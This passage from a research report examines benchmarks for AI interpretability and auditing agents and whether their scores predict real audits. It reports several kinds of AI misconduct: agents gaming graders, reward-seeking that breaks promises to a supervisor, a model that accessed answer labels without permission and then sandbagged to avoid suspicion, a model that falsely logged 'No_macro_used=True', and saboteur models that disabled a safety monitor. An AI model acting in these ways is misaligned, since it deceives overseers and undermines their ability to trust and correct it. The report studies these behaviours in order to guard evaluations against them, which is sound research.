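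Faithfulness in MechRL measures how closely the circuit's predictions match the full model's, and it can't exceed 1. The agent therefore can't score highly by finding circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, as MAttr did on MIB.

Khadka trained one agent on twelve behaviours, four variants each of three tasks: indirect object identification, completing a span of years with a later year, and naming the next argument in a Python function's documentation. It then tested the agent on seven other behaviours, such as choosing "he" or "she" for a named person. Without further training, the agent reached a faithfulness of 0.997 on pronouns and 0.826 on simple syllogisms. After 80 more rounds of training on each new behaviour, all seven circuits had a faithfulness of at least 0.89. Agents trained from scratch for 200 rounds produced circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times as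 large. The original training evidently taught the agent something about pruning in general.

The reward uses no known answers, but Khadka checked the circuits against published ones. Across the six held-out behaviours with named components, the circuits contained 42 of the 44 named components. This check is lenient, because a circuit with several hundred connections can touch a large share of the model's 156 attention heads and MLPs. It is more convincing that removing the circuit destroyed the behaviour and that random circuits of the same size didn't reproduce it.

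MechRL isn't yet a better way to find circuits than ACDC, which found smaller circuits for nine of ten behaviours. For pronouns, ACDC's circuit had 67 connections and MechRL's had 390. The trained agent needs about 2,500 runs of the model per behaviour, fewer than ACDC's 3,400 to 20,000, but the extra training for a new behaviour takes about 40,000 runs and the original training took about 600,000. All the tests used the model the agent trained on, so they show that its skill carries over to new behaviours but not whether it carries over to new models.

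### Activation oracles

Another approach is to train a tool that an agent can consult. Activation oracles, which the AuditBench agent used, are language models fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained them on about a million questions with checkable answers. Some questions are about a hidden instruction, such as one telling the model to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In the remaining tasks, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the text that the activations come from, so any text can be used for training without labelling.

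The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, one for each activation vector. At each placeholder, the researchers add the vector $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$, scaled to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with planted secrets, although the oracles had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models. One set of models hints at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method. On models that follow hidden encoded instructions, it scored 59 per cent against 52. More varied training helped. Ten of twelve combinations of model and test gave their best results when the training included every type of question.

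The training has a weakness, however, because an oracle that has learned to predict nearby words can answer many questions by reconstructing the text and reasoning about that. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes three tests in which reconstructing the text can't help, and oracles scored at or near chance on all of them. In one, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, and it gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues improved the training data and the way activations enter the oracle, but found only marginal gains in capability.

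It is also unclear whether oracles help agents. The best black-box tools did better than oracles on AuditBench, and reading the transcript worked as well as using oracles on behaviours that nobody had planted.

The AuditBench results may slightly overstate how well the tools work, because Sheshadri and colleagues tuned them on 12 of the 56 target models and seem to have included those models in the published averages. One of the 12 was the model sceptical of AI regulation, on which both oracles and autoencoders did well. But tuning can't fully explain the tools' successes, because half of the 12 came from a group of models on which white-box tools made almost no difference.

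### Other training on planted answers

Researchers have also trained models to describe what fine-tuning changed in them. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning, which starts with many fine-tuned versions of a model and a correct description of each change. It trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes any of these versions describe its own change. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) followed a similar approach. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives an example of a training pair in which the question is how the model's behaviour changed and the answer is that it became more likely to agree with the user's stated opinion. Researchers then test the adapter on fine-tuned models it wasn't trained on.

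These methods train on planted answers, since researchers know what they changed in each model. But an adapter only answers questions and doesn't choose or run experiments or revise a hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues mention earlier work by Chowdhury and others that trained investigator agents with reinforcement learning, but those agents learned to find prompts that elicit a specified harmful behaviour, not to identify an unknown one.

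No one seems to have published work that uses reinforcement learning to train a language-model agent to investigate target models with built-in answers. The effect of such training on an agent like HyVE therefore has to be inferred from MechRL, the oracles and experiments in other fields.

### Earning points without understanding

An agent in training would find several shortcuts on existing benchmarks. On Pando, it could guess from the examples. When a rule consists of a single question, GPT-5.1 predicts 94.4 per cent of decisions from ten examples alone, and RelP raises this to 96.6. An agent could therefore earn nearly all of the reward on those models without looking inside them.

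Zhong and colleagues' results also suggest how to reduce the reward for guessing. RelP's advantage grows from about 5 points with ten examples to about 10 with three. For four-question rules, RelP adds only 3.6 points of accuracy but 22.7 points of F1 on naming the right fields. A developer who wants to reward use of the tool could therefore provide few examples and score how well the agent names the fields.

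An agent could also learn the habits of whoever made the target models. Pando's rules split numerical fields near the median, and car prices are spread evenly from $5,000 to $100,000. After enough training, an agent might always guess a price threshold of about $52,500. That guess would often be close, but useless on a model whose rule came from somewhere else.

AuditBench is even more exposed, because it has only 14 hidden behaviours and the agent may submit ten guesses. An agent that had learned the list could name ten of them without querying the target and be right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the best agent that Sheshadri and colleagues tested. This doesn't affect their results, because AuditBench was built to compare tools and their agent had no such training. But nobody should use the same 56 models for both training and testing.

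When a language model grades the answers, an agent can learn to write whatever the judge scores highly. AgenticInterpBench gives half credit for partly correct notes, so an agent unsure what an attention head does could learn to write a vague note for half credit instead of risking a precise claim. Taking the lower of two judges' scores makes it harder to exploit a weakness in one judge, but not a weakness that both share.

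### Agents that learn to satisfy the grader

A more general shortcut is to learn what the grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

To measure reward-seeking, they fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learns that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learns the reverse. Both then face a coding task that they can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies break the promise.

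Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. An earlier version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The trend was weaker or absent on some other tasks.

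An interpretability agent trained on known answers could develop the same tendency. As long as the answer key is right, an agent that has learned to find the truth and one that has learned to satisfy the grader will submit the same reports, even on a hidden test set. They would differ on a real model with no answer key, where the second agent might write whatever explanation a reader is likely to accept.

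Nobody seems to have tested an interpretability agent for this. Researchers could adapt the method by teaching one copy of an agent that graders prefer complete explanations and another that graders prefer explanations that admit gaps, then comparing the copies' reports on a circuit neither can fully explain.

### Optimisation that worked

Agents can also make real progress on a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 reduced ten faults, including deception and flattery, in small language models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them and sharing the results.

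For each of three to five benchmarks $b$, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares, so they couldn't succeed by fitting one benchmark and ignoring the others. A method that closes 40 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 27 per cent but a geometric mean of zero.

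Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and had independent errors, the top score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high.

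The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents never saw, where the top method beat the untreated model for all ten faults. Most of the gains also appeared in automated conversations of up to five turns and in larger models. However, when the agents optimised a single benchmark, the result didn't generalise.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One described its situation as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents imitated the format of the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

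This is encouraging for optimisation against varied, well-guarded scores, but the agents' work is easier to check here than in interpretability. Anyone can test whether the model they trained still flatters people. There is no equally direct test of an interpretability agent's account of the next model when that model has no known answer.

### Guarding the score

The simplest protection against luck is to test the winner on new target models. A developer can generate new programs quickly, though training realistic networks to follow them takes longer. Chen and colleagues used one hidden benchmark to choose between their leading methods and a separate audit for the final test, because the benchmark used to choose a winner no longer gives an unbiased score for it. Repeating the test with new random seeds also removes most of the benefit of a lucky rerun.

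The answers have to stay private, and the agent should get few chances to score its work. In AgenticInterpBench, each of the 163 components has one of five role labels. An agent that learned its total score after every change could work out all the labels in fewer than 500 scoring calls without examining any of the models.

Agents sometimes appear to tune their work to a score they can check. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents doing data-science tasks could call a tool that scored their work against the test answers. In 4.4 per cent of 4,800 runs, they called it at least five times, and in one case 111 times. Most of these calls came after the agents had edited files without rerunning any code, which suggests that they were tuning to the answers. Excluding these runs barely changed the average results, but training on the score would reinforce the habit if it raised the score.

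More capable agents may also seek out the answers. Højmark and colleagues report that in Anthropic's testing, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Developers therefore can't rely on implausibly high scores to reveal a leak. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to block access to the hidden data, and had a monitor read each method's code before it ran. Singh and colleagues suggest putting tests behind an interface so that agents never see the questions or expected answers as text.

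Testing an agent on new models from the same generator doesn't show whether it has learned patterns specific to that generator, so a developer should also hold back whole families of target models. On Pando, this could mean training on decision trees and testing on rules that add up points. On InterpBench, it would mean keeping all models with the same circuit on one side of the split, and on AuditBench, holding back behaviours and training methods together. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on target models trained in many different ways.

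Each score also needs a control that shows how well the agent could do without the skill being tested. For agents with white-box tools, the control is a strong black-box agent. For activation oracles, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends asking the same questions without the activations.

Realistic target models would also help, but developers can over-optimise realism too. Wang and colleagues propose several measures of how realistic a model with a planted behaviour is, and find that these measures correlate with auditors' performance on it. They warn that the measures are only proxies, so target models trained to score well on them may still differ from natural models in ways that matter to an agent.

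## Whether scores predict success on real models

The questions an agent might face about real models range from what one attention head in Llama-3-8B does when the model adds three numbers to whether a frontier model awaiting release has a hidden goal. In both cases, ordinary training produced the mechanism, and there is no known answer to check the agent's against.

An experimenter can test an explanation of what an attention head does. If the head carries the second number to the end of the prompt, disabling it should make the model answer as if that number were missing. An experimenter can also find support for a claim that a model has a hidden aim, for instance by provoking the resulting behaviour at will or tracing it to the training data. A claim that a model has no hidden aim is much harder to confirm, because another test might still reveal one.

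### Three agents on a Llama circuit

Khan and colleagues made the most direct published comparison in a small trial of HyVE on Llama-3-8B. Other researchers had already located the core of the circuit that completes prompts of the form "A+B+C=". Khan and colleagues chose ten components for the agents to explain: five attention heads in layers 15 and 16 that carry the numbers to the last position, three later MLPs and two later heads. They worked out each component's role by intervening on 99 prompts that the model answered correctly.

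Khan and colleagues deliberately included four components, out of ten, that have little effect on the answer, to see whether an agent would notice. The two later heads are especially easy to misjudge because they look important through the logit lens. Another head, L16H1, is a backup. Disabling it alone has no effect because two other heads carry the same number. HyVE running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 first took L16H1 for the main carrier of the third number. When disabling it had no effect, HyVE proposed that it was a backup and disabled it together with the other two heads, and accuracy fell further.

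Three people graded the descriptions, and the majority verdict counted.

| Language model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had led the benchmark on written notes, just ahead of Claude, with GPT-5.4 third. On role labels, Claude had led, followed by Gemini and GPT-5.4. The rank correlation with the Llama results is therefore

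$$\rho_{\text{notes}} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{3 \times 8} = -0.5 \qquad\qquad \rho_{\text{labels}} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{3 \times 8} = +0.5$$

Higher benchmark scores predict either more or less success on Llama, depending on which score one uses. Three agents are too few to establish whether the benchmark predicts success, because they can be ranked in only six orders, so even a perfect rank correlation would arise by chance one time in six.

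Gemini's failure on this circuit is probably not due to chance alone. If the components were independent, a gap as large as eight correct descriptions versus one would arise by chance about once in 180 trials. But they aren't independent. Gemini's tendency to mistake attention patterns or logit-lens signals for causes could explain most of its seven errors.

AgenticInterpBench gives an agent little reason to check whether the listed components matter. SIIT, the method that produced the benchmark's models, forces them to matter, so an agent that assumes they do will usually be right. On the Llama circuit, the same assumption is wrong for four components in ten. This may explain Gemini's drop in score, but nobody has tested it. Benchmark makers could do so by adding idle and backup components to the circuits they give agents, then checking whether Gemini's score falls.

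Khan and colleagues derived the Llama answers with the same sort of experiments that HyVE runs, so an agent that overlooked the same things they did would still score well. It is less of a concern that models might recall the answers from training, because the paper on the addition circuit came out after the reported training cutoffs of all three models.

### Ranking methods on built and natural models

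There is more data on algorithms that locate circuits. For MIB, Mueller and colleagues trained a model with a known circuit for indirect object identification. They scored ten methods by how well each ranked the true connections (AUROC, higher is better). They also scored the same methods on ordinarily trained models that do the same task, using circuit-model distance (CMD, lower is better).

| Method | Built model (AUROC) | GPT-2 (CMD) | Qwen-2.5 (CMD) |
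|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, optimised constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, counterfactual activations | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients, whole components | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
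| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The three plain versions of edge attribution patching (EAP) differ in what they substitute for a removed connection's activations. The information flow routes method runs no causal tests and keeps a connection if one component's output closely resembles the next component's input.

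Mueller and colleagues published these scores but did not correlate them. The next table gives rank correlations calculated for this report from their scores, excluding the random ranking. A positive correlation means that methods that score better on one model tend to score better on the other. The last column also excludes exact patching, which Mueller and colleagues had to run on fewer examples.

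| Pair of models | All ten methods | Without exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| Built model and GPT-2 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Built model and Qwen-2.5 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

Across all ten methods, the ranking on the built model predicts the ranking on Qwen about as well as the GPT-2 ranking does, but it doesn't predict the ranking on GPT-2. Exact patching strongly affects these results because it came first on GPT-2, ninth on Qwen and last on the built model. Without it, the GPT-2 and Qwen rankings are very similar to each other and much less similar to the built model's. MIB also reports scores for seven of the methods on two larger models, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. Their rankings have a correlation of 0.96 with each other, but only 0.67 and 0.62, respectively, with the built model's.

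EAP-IG-activations ranked first on the built model and at or near the top on all four natural models, so a developer who chose it from the built model's ranking would have done well. That ranking was less useful for the methods below it. The information flow routes method tied with EAP-IG-inputs on the built model, but on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 it did worse than a random ranking, while EAP-IG-inputs was close to perfect.

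Ten methods are too few for firm conclusions. A correlation has to reach about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and the methods aren't independent, since half of them are versions of EAP. The methods are also scored differently on the built model and GPT-2. The GPT-2 score, CMD, uses counterfactual activations, which favours methods that also used them to search for the circuit. The versions of EAP that use averages or constants may do badly on GPT-2 partly for that reason. Scoring the methods by CMD on the built model as well would show how much of the disagreement comes from the metric and how much from the model. The comparison also includes only one built model, whose task is a single kind of sentence.

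### One habit, many recipes

On AuditBench, the agent's success depended on how researchers had planted a behaviour, but the models may also have differed in how strongly they showed it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski and colleagues) controlled for that difference.

They planted three harmless habits in two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training recipes for each habit. Six of these came from applying three methods with and without unrelated data mixed in. Two of the methods, training on example conversations and training on invented documents, are the ones AuditBench uses. The third is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another.

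In the seventh recipe, they rewrote part of OLMo's own DPO data and reran the DPO stage, so that the model learned the habit during its normal training.

Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until models with the same habit showed it about equally often on relevant prompts, whichever recipe was used to train them. Nearly all were within 6 percentage points of the model trained with the seventh recipe. The habits hardly ever appeared on other prompts. Including repeats and models trained on a second dataset, there were 61 models. The researchers then tried to detect the habits with four white-box tools: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that works better in early layers.

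Interpretability tools gave widely varying results on models that behaved almost identically but had been trained with different recipes. Activation oracles revealed the trained habit 41.1 per cent of the time on average, but only 10.8 per cent of the time when the model had learned it during normal training. The ranking of the other recipes depended on the habit, the tool and sometimes the base model. Mixing in unrelated data, which other researchers had recommended for realism, lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Shuffling the training data had little effect on the results, so the differences between recipes aren't just random variation in training.

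Distillation made the habits even harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 further models, the students, on conversations written by models that already had a habit. Each student had a different base model from its teacher. Oracles revealed the habit only 16.3 per cent of the time in students of the trained models and 5.6 per cent of the time in students of DPO-trained models.

These results undermine any score that comes from a single recipe. Suppose one agent relies on activation oracles and another on the logit lens. One recipe might put the first agent ahead and another recipe the second, and a benchmark with one recipe would report whichever result its makers happened to produce. Adding more behaviours doesn't solve this. If an agent's results vary between recipes with variance $\sigma_r^2$ and between models made with the same recipe with variance $\sigma_m^2$, the variance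 of its average score over $R$ recipes with $B$ models each is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{RB}$$

In an invented example, scores have a standard deviation of 15 points between recipes and 20 points between models from the same recipe. With 56 models from one recipe, the standard error of an agent's mean score is 15.2 points, and adding more models from that recipe can't bring it below 15. With 8 models from each of seven recipes, it is 6.3 points. When two agents are tested on the same models, part of the recipe effect cancels out of the comparison, but the part that favours one agent's tools over the other's remains.

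Szablewski and colleagues call models from a single recipe weak proxies and recommend testing on many recipes, including distilled models. But even seven recipes cover only some of the ways researchers plant habits, and a natural fault may have arisen in another way. The models are also small, the habits are harmless, and the main tests let the tools compare each model with the original it came from, which an auditor of a frontier model may not have.

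### From planted behaviours to frontier audits

Anthropic has tested agents on planted behaviours and then used them on its own new models. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three of them. The first, an investigator with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools, succeeded in 13 per cent of its attempts to find the hidden objective in the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. It tended to stick to its early ideas, and running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The second writes tests for a specified behaviour, and 88 per cent of its runs produced a test that could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. The third holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. With a person reviewing the transcripts, it found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

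The investigator and the conversational agent then helped audit Claude 4 and found several notable behaviours, including a "spiritual bliss" state that some long conversations drifted into. This shows that agents that do well on planted behaviours can also find natural ones. The share they find is unknown, because nobody knows how many Claude 4 has. Even for more behaviours of the same kind as the planted ones, a test on ten gives only a rough estimate of that share, since finding 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate of about 35 to 93 per cent. Anthropic didn't report weaker agents' results on Claude 4, so the audit can't show whether agents with better benchmark scores also do better audits.

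In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's real audit on models with known answers. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two benign versions. The automated auditor Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. In one, a saboteur's fix for a crashing safety monitor was to empty the monitor's lists of warning signs. A researcher who normally reviews such audits then had two hours to judge the five models and got all of them right.

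The agent alone exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on single transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but the agent lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into a report and average scores. The benign versions also misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5, which made the saboteurs stand out less. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have succeeded alone if the saboteurs had been compared with the released model. An agent's score can therefore depend on the models the target is compared with as well as on the target. The saboteurs made no attempt to hide, so the result provides little evidence about whether the agent would catch a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

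Researchers at Anthropic have also used one interpretability tool on both planted and natural problems. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

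where $h$ is the activation, $V$ writes the description and $R$ reconstructs the activation. This requires no known answers, unlike the training of activation oracles. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it at finding the hidden objective in a model trained to have one. MindStudio's *Anthropic's NLA Auditor Experiment* gives success rates of 12 to 15 per cent with the tool and under 3 per cent without.

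In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped people explain a fault that nobody had planted. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on Russian as the user's first language before anything in the prompt pointed that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data. This is about as close as anyone has come to having a known answer for a frontier model.

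Other findings had to rely on indirect checks. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number although its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward did appear in the descriptions of its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. Opus then gave odd numbers more often, which suggests that the description had captured a cause of its choice. Because the descriptions also contain many false details, the researchers trust themes that recur across several words more than single claims.

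Audits of frontier models have missed things too. Before Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview widely, a team tested it for 24 hours and found no coherent misaligned goals. According to *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, this testing missed the most concerning behaviours, which were found later. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. If a developer marked an agent correct for finding no problems in a model, they would sometimes have to change the grade months later.

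### Whether built models can be made realistic enough

Wang and colleagues argue that researchers can make planted-behaviour models much more realistic, and they offer a way to do it. After training a model to show the behaviour, they move its weights part of the way back to the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

Here $W_0$ is the original model, and $q$ is between 0 and 1. At $q = 0.7$, the model keeps 70 per cent of the change from training. A lower $q$ preserves more of the original model's abilities but weakens the behaviour, so researchers have to look for a value that keeps enough of both. Wang and colleagues also recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning.

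Pando's released car-buying models had only 86 per cent of the original model's score for chat quality and 47 per cent of its score for natural reasoning. Retraining 80 of them with DPO restored much of both. The logit lens, which had been useless on Pando, improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality recovered most. Across 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the correlation between general knowledge and the lens's success was 0.76. Some tools may therefore have failed on earlier benchmarks partly because the target models were damaged, and developers who dropped those tools because of the results may have made a mistake.

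One argument against built models is that researchers can't be sure what mechanism a model learns through ordinary training, but if they force it to learn a particular mechanism, they can't be sure that the mechanism or the training resembles anything in a natural model. Better training doesn't remove this problem, because a model can match the original model on every measure Wang and colleagues propose and still store its planted behaviour in an unusual way.

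The findings also differ on whether more realistic models are easier to read. Wang and colleagues found that models closer to the original were easier to read with the logit lens. Szablewski and colleagues found that planting a habit during normal training, which also seems more realistic, usually made the habit harder to read. These findings can both be true, since the first concerns damage to the rest of the model and the second concerns how the habit was planted. But because they differ, nobody can say whether scores on today's models are too high or too low.

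The language-switching fault in Opus 4.6 supports the use of built models because it came from supervised fine-tuning on faulty examples, which is close to how researchers plant behaviours on purpose. Agents that can trace a planted behaviour to its source might well trace a fault like this one. The grader-related behaviour of Mythos Preview looks less like the behaviours in these benchmarks. During training, the model used a macro that its instructions prohibited and then wrote "No_macro_used=True" into its script, while the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader. Nobody seems to have planted this behaviour, and it may well have developed because training rewarded it.

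Built models therefore seem realistic enough for finding flaws in tools and for practising on faults that come from bad examples. But there is very little evidence that they can rank agents for frontier audits. More realistic training data alone won't supply that evidence, which requires scoring the same agents on both built and frontier models.

### What a decisive study would need

Such a study would give a set of agents a benchmark score and a real-model score, and calculate the correlation. The number of agents needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation $r$ at the 5 per cent level is approximately

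$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{arctanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

| True correlation | Agents needed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 47 |
| 0.3 | 85 |

Twenty agents would be enough to show that a correlation of 0.6 isn't zero, but too few to estimate it precisely. If the study found a correlation of 0.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.8.

Noisy scores make the task harder, because they shrink the correlation that the study can observe:

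$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

$R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two scores, meaning the share of each score's variation between agents that reflects real differences. With a reliability of 0.8 for the benchmark and 0.5 for the real-model score, a true correlation of 0.6 would show up as 0.38, and the study would need more than 50 agents. Adding real-model questions until the scores are reliable is probably easier than finding 30 more agents that differ in interesting ways.

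The agents shouldn't all be variants of the same few language models, and the study has to account for general ability. If benchmark scores and real-model scores each correlate at 0.8 with general ability, they will correlate at 0.64 with each other even if interpretability skill has no effect on either. A control task with no neural network in it would help separate interpretability skill from general ability.

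Running 20 agents on the benchmark would cost less than $3,000, given that a full run of HyVE on AgenticInterpBench cost Khan and colleagues between $34 and $148 for each proprietary model. Testing the agents on real models would take most of the work. If 20 agents each explained 30 circuits of ten components, and three people graded the description of every component, the graders would have to make 18,000 judgements in total.

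Scoring predictions instead would avoid most of that work and wouldn't need an agreed explanation. After studying a circuit, each agent could predict the results of experiments it hasn't run, such as how far accuracy falls when someone disables L16H1 together with two other heads. The researchers would fix the list of experiments in advance, run them and compare the results with the predictions. The circuits should be unpublished and include backups and idle components in natural proportions. An agent might predict well without writing a readable explanation, so people would still have to check a sample of the written reports.

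Developers could test agents on hidden behaviours by using natural faults whose cause they have found but not published. The faulty translations behind Opus 4.6's language switching would have made a good test case if Anthropic hadn't published them. An agent would get the affected version of the model without the training data, and the developer would check the agent's explanation against the records. Only developers have the models and the records, and each case works only until its answer becomes public. The cases would also be limited to faults that somebody managed to explain, which are probably easier than average.

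The study should also test some agents before and after their makers optimise them on the benchmark. A correlation between benchmark scores and success on real models, among agents not optimised on the benchmark, would support using it to rank existing agents. It wouldn't show that training an agent to score higher makes it better on a real model. Comparing the two versions of each agent on the same real circuits would test that directly. No one seems to have published such a study, even at a smaller scale.
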